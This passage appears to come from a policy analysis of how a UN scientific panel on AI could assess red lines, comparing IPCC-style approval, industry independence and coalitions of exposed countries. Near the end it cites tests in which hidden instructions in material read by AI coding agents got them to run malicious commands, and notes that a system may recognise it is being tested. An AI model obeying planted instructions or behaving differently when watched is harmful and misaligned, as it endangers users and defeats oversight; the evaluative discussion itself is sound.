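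Some bans would take away far more benefits than others. A ban on AI-generated child abuse material takes away almost nothing of value. According to the UN panel, a ban on all use of generative AI by minors would conflict with useful applications in education and health care and would not protect adults. Comparing a narrow ban with a broad one in this way would be useful to governments and would not require measuring what the most advanced systems can do.

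### Arguments over an IPCC for AI

While the UN was still negotiating over its panel, Morse, Trager and Lall suggested in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) that the panel involve governments as the IPCC does, but without requiring consensus. Independent experts would write a yearly report, and a council of 40 governments would approve it, by a two-thirds majority if necessary. Any government on the council could add a dissenting footnote. Morse and colleagues argue that governments are more likely to use a report they helped approve. They also wanted one group of experts to propose possible thresholds for capabilities and risk, which the IPCC has never done for warming.

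They argue against consensus on the grounds that AI changes too quickly for it and raises issues beyond the scope of a traditional scientific panel. The approval session in Incheon partly supports this. Under a two-thirds rule, Saudi Arabia and Egypt could not have held up the summary over the sentence on national pledges, and a footnote would have recorded their objection. But the same rule would let 27 of the 40 governments overrule the experts and rewrite a finding. In Incheon, the IPCC authors could at least insist that the wording fit the underlying chapters.

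The UN instead left approval to the panel's members. The brief on the Hugging Face breach might have taken much longer if governments had reviewed it line by line.

It is harder to make a panel independent of industry in AI than in climate science. Morse and colleagues wanted to keep people with direct ties to companies or governments off the main expert committee, but they also noted that people in industry know the most about what AI can do. They therefore proposed an industry advisory council and up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. Outside experts are more credible judges of a red line, but they depend on the companies for much of the evidence.

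On balance, the IPCC's method is better suited to assessing a ban on a use of AI than a capability threshold. The effects of a ban unfold over years, so governments have time to review and endorse an assessment. A threshold needs short, frequent assessments that experts can publish on their own.

### Which countries could press for a line

Like the small island states on warming, many developing countries do little to create the risk from AI but are heavily exposed to it. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters and China 15%, according to the UN panel. The panel also considers the global South especially vulnerable to misuse, and cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the South, that take no part in the main discussions on governing AI.

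Barbados, an AOSIS member, has come closest to taking up the islands' role. On 23 November 2026 it hosted a summit on AI safety with the UN in Bridgetown. Secretary-General Guterres called there for talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He also repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons, which the UN panel's mandate excludes. The summit's aims included comparable assessments and common terminology, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Governments would need both before agreeing on a threshold, but neither report mentions a proposed one for the most capable systems.

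The islands wanted other countries to emit less, but many countries without advanced AI want more of it, which is why some distrusted the word "safety" in earlier UN talks. These countries might unite more readily behind a ban on a use that harms their own people, such as sexual deepfakes of children, than behind a limit on AI capability.

Richer countries with large markets have leverage that the islands lacked. In a message to the Bridgetown summit, President Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for market access. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had already signed the call. An alliance of exposed countries and large markets would resemble the High Ambition Coalition at the Paris climate talks, but it would still need a specific line to campaign for.

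### What a panel could assess now

| Kind of red line | What a panel could report now | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use | Prevalence, enforcement and lost benefits, compared between countries | A full report, updated as evidence builds up |
| Ban on a behaviour | How often systems break the rule under stated tests | A brief for each generation of systems |
| Capability threshold | When systems will probably cross it, and how the answer depends on the definition | A short brief every few months |

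A panel assessing a ban on a behaviour can report failures but cannot prove that a system will never fail. The UN panel cites tests in which attackers hid instructions in material that AI coding agents read, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. A government that wanted to prohibit this behaviour could use such figures to judge how far current systems are from complying. A rate close to zero would be weaker evidence that a system complies, because testers may not have found the right attack or the system may have recognised the test.

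A panel given the hypothetical request could report that, if recent trends hold, safeguards required from 8 hours would apply three to four months earlier than safeguards required from 16 hours. It could also report that whether a given system has crossed the higher line may depend on the scoring rule, and that both lines would be less effective for open-weight models than for closed ones. It could not yet estimate how much harm the stricter line would prevent.
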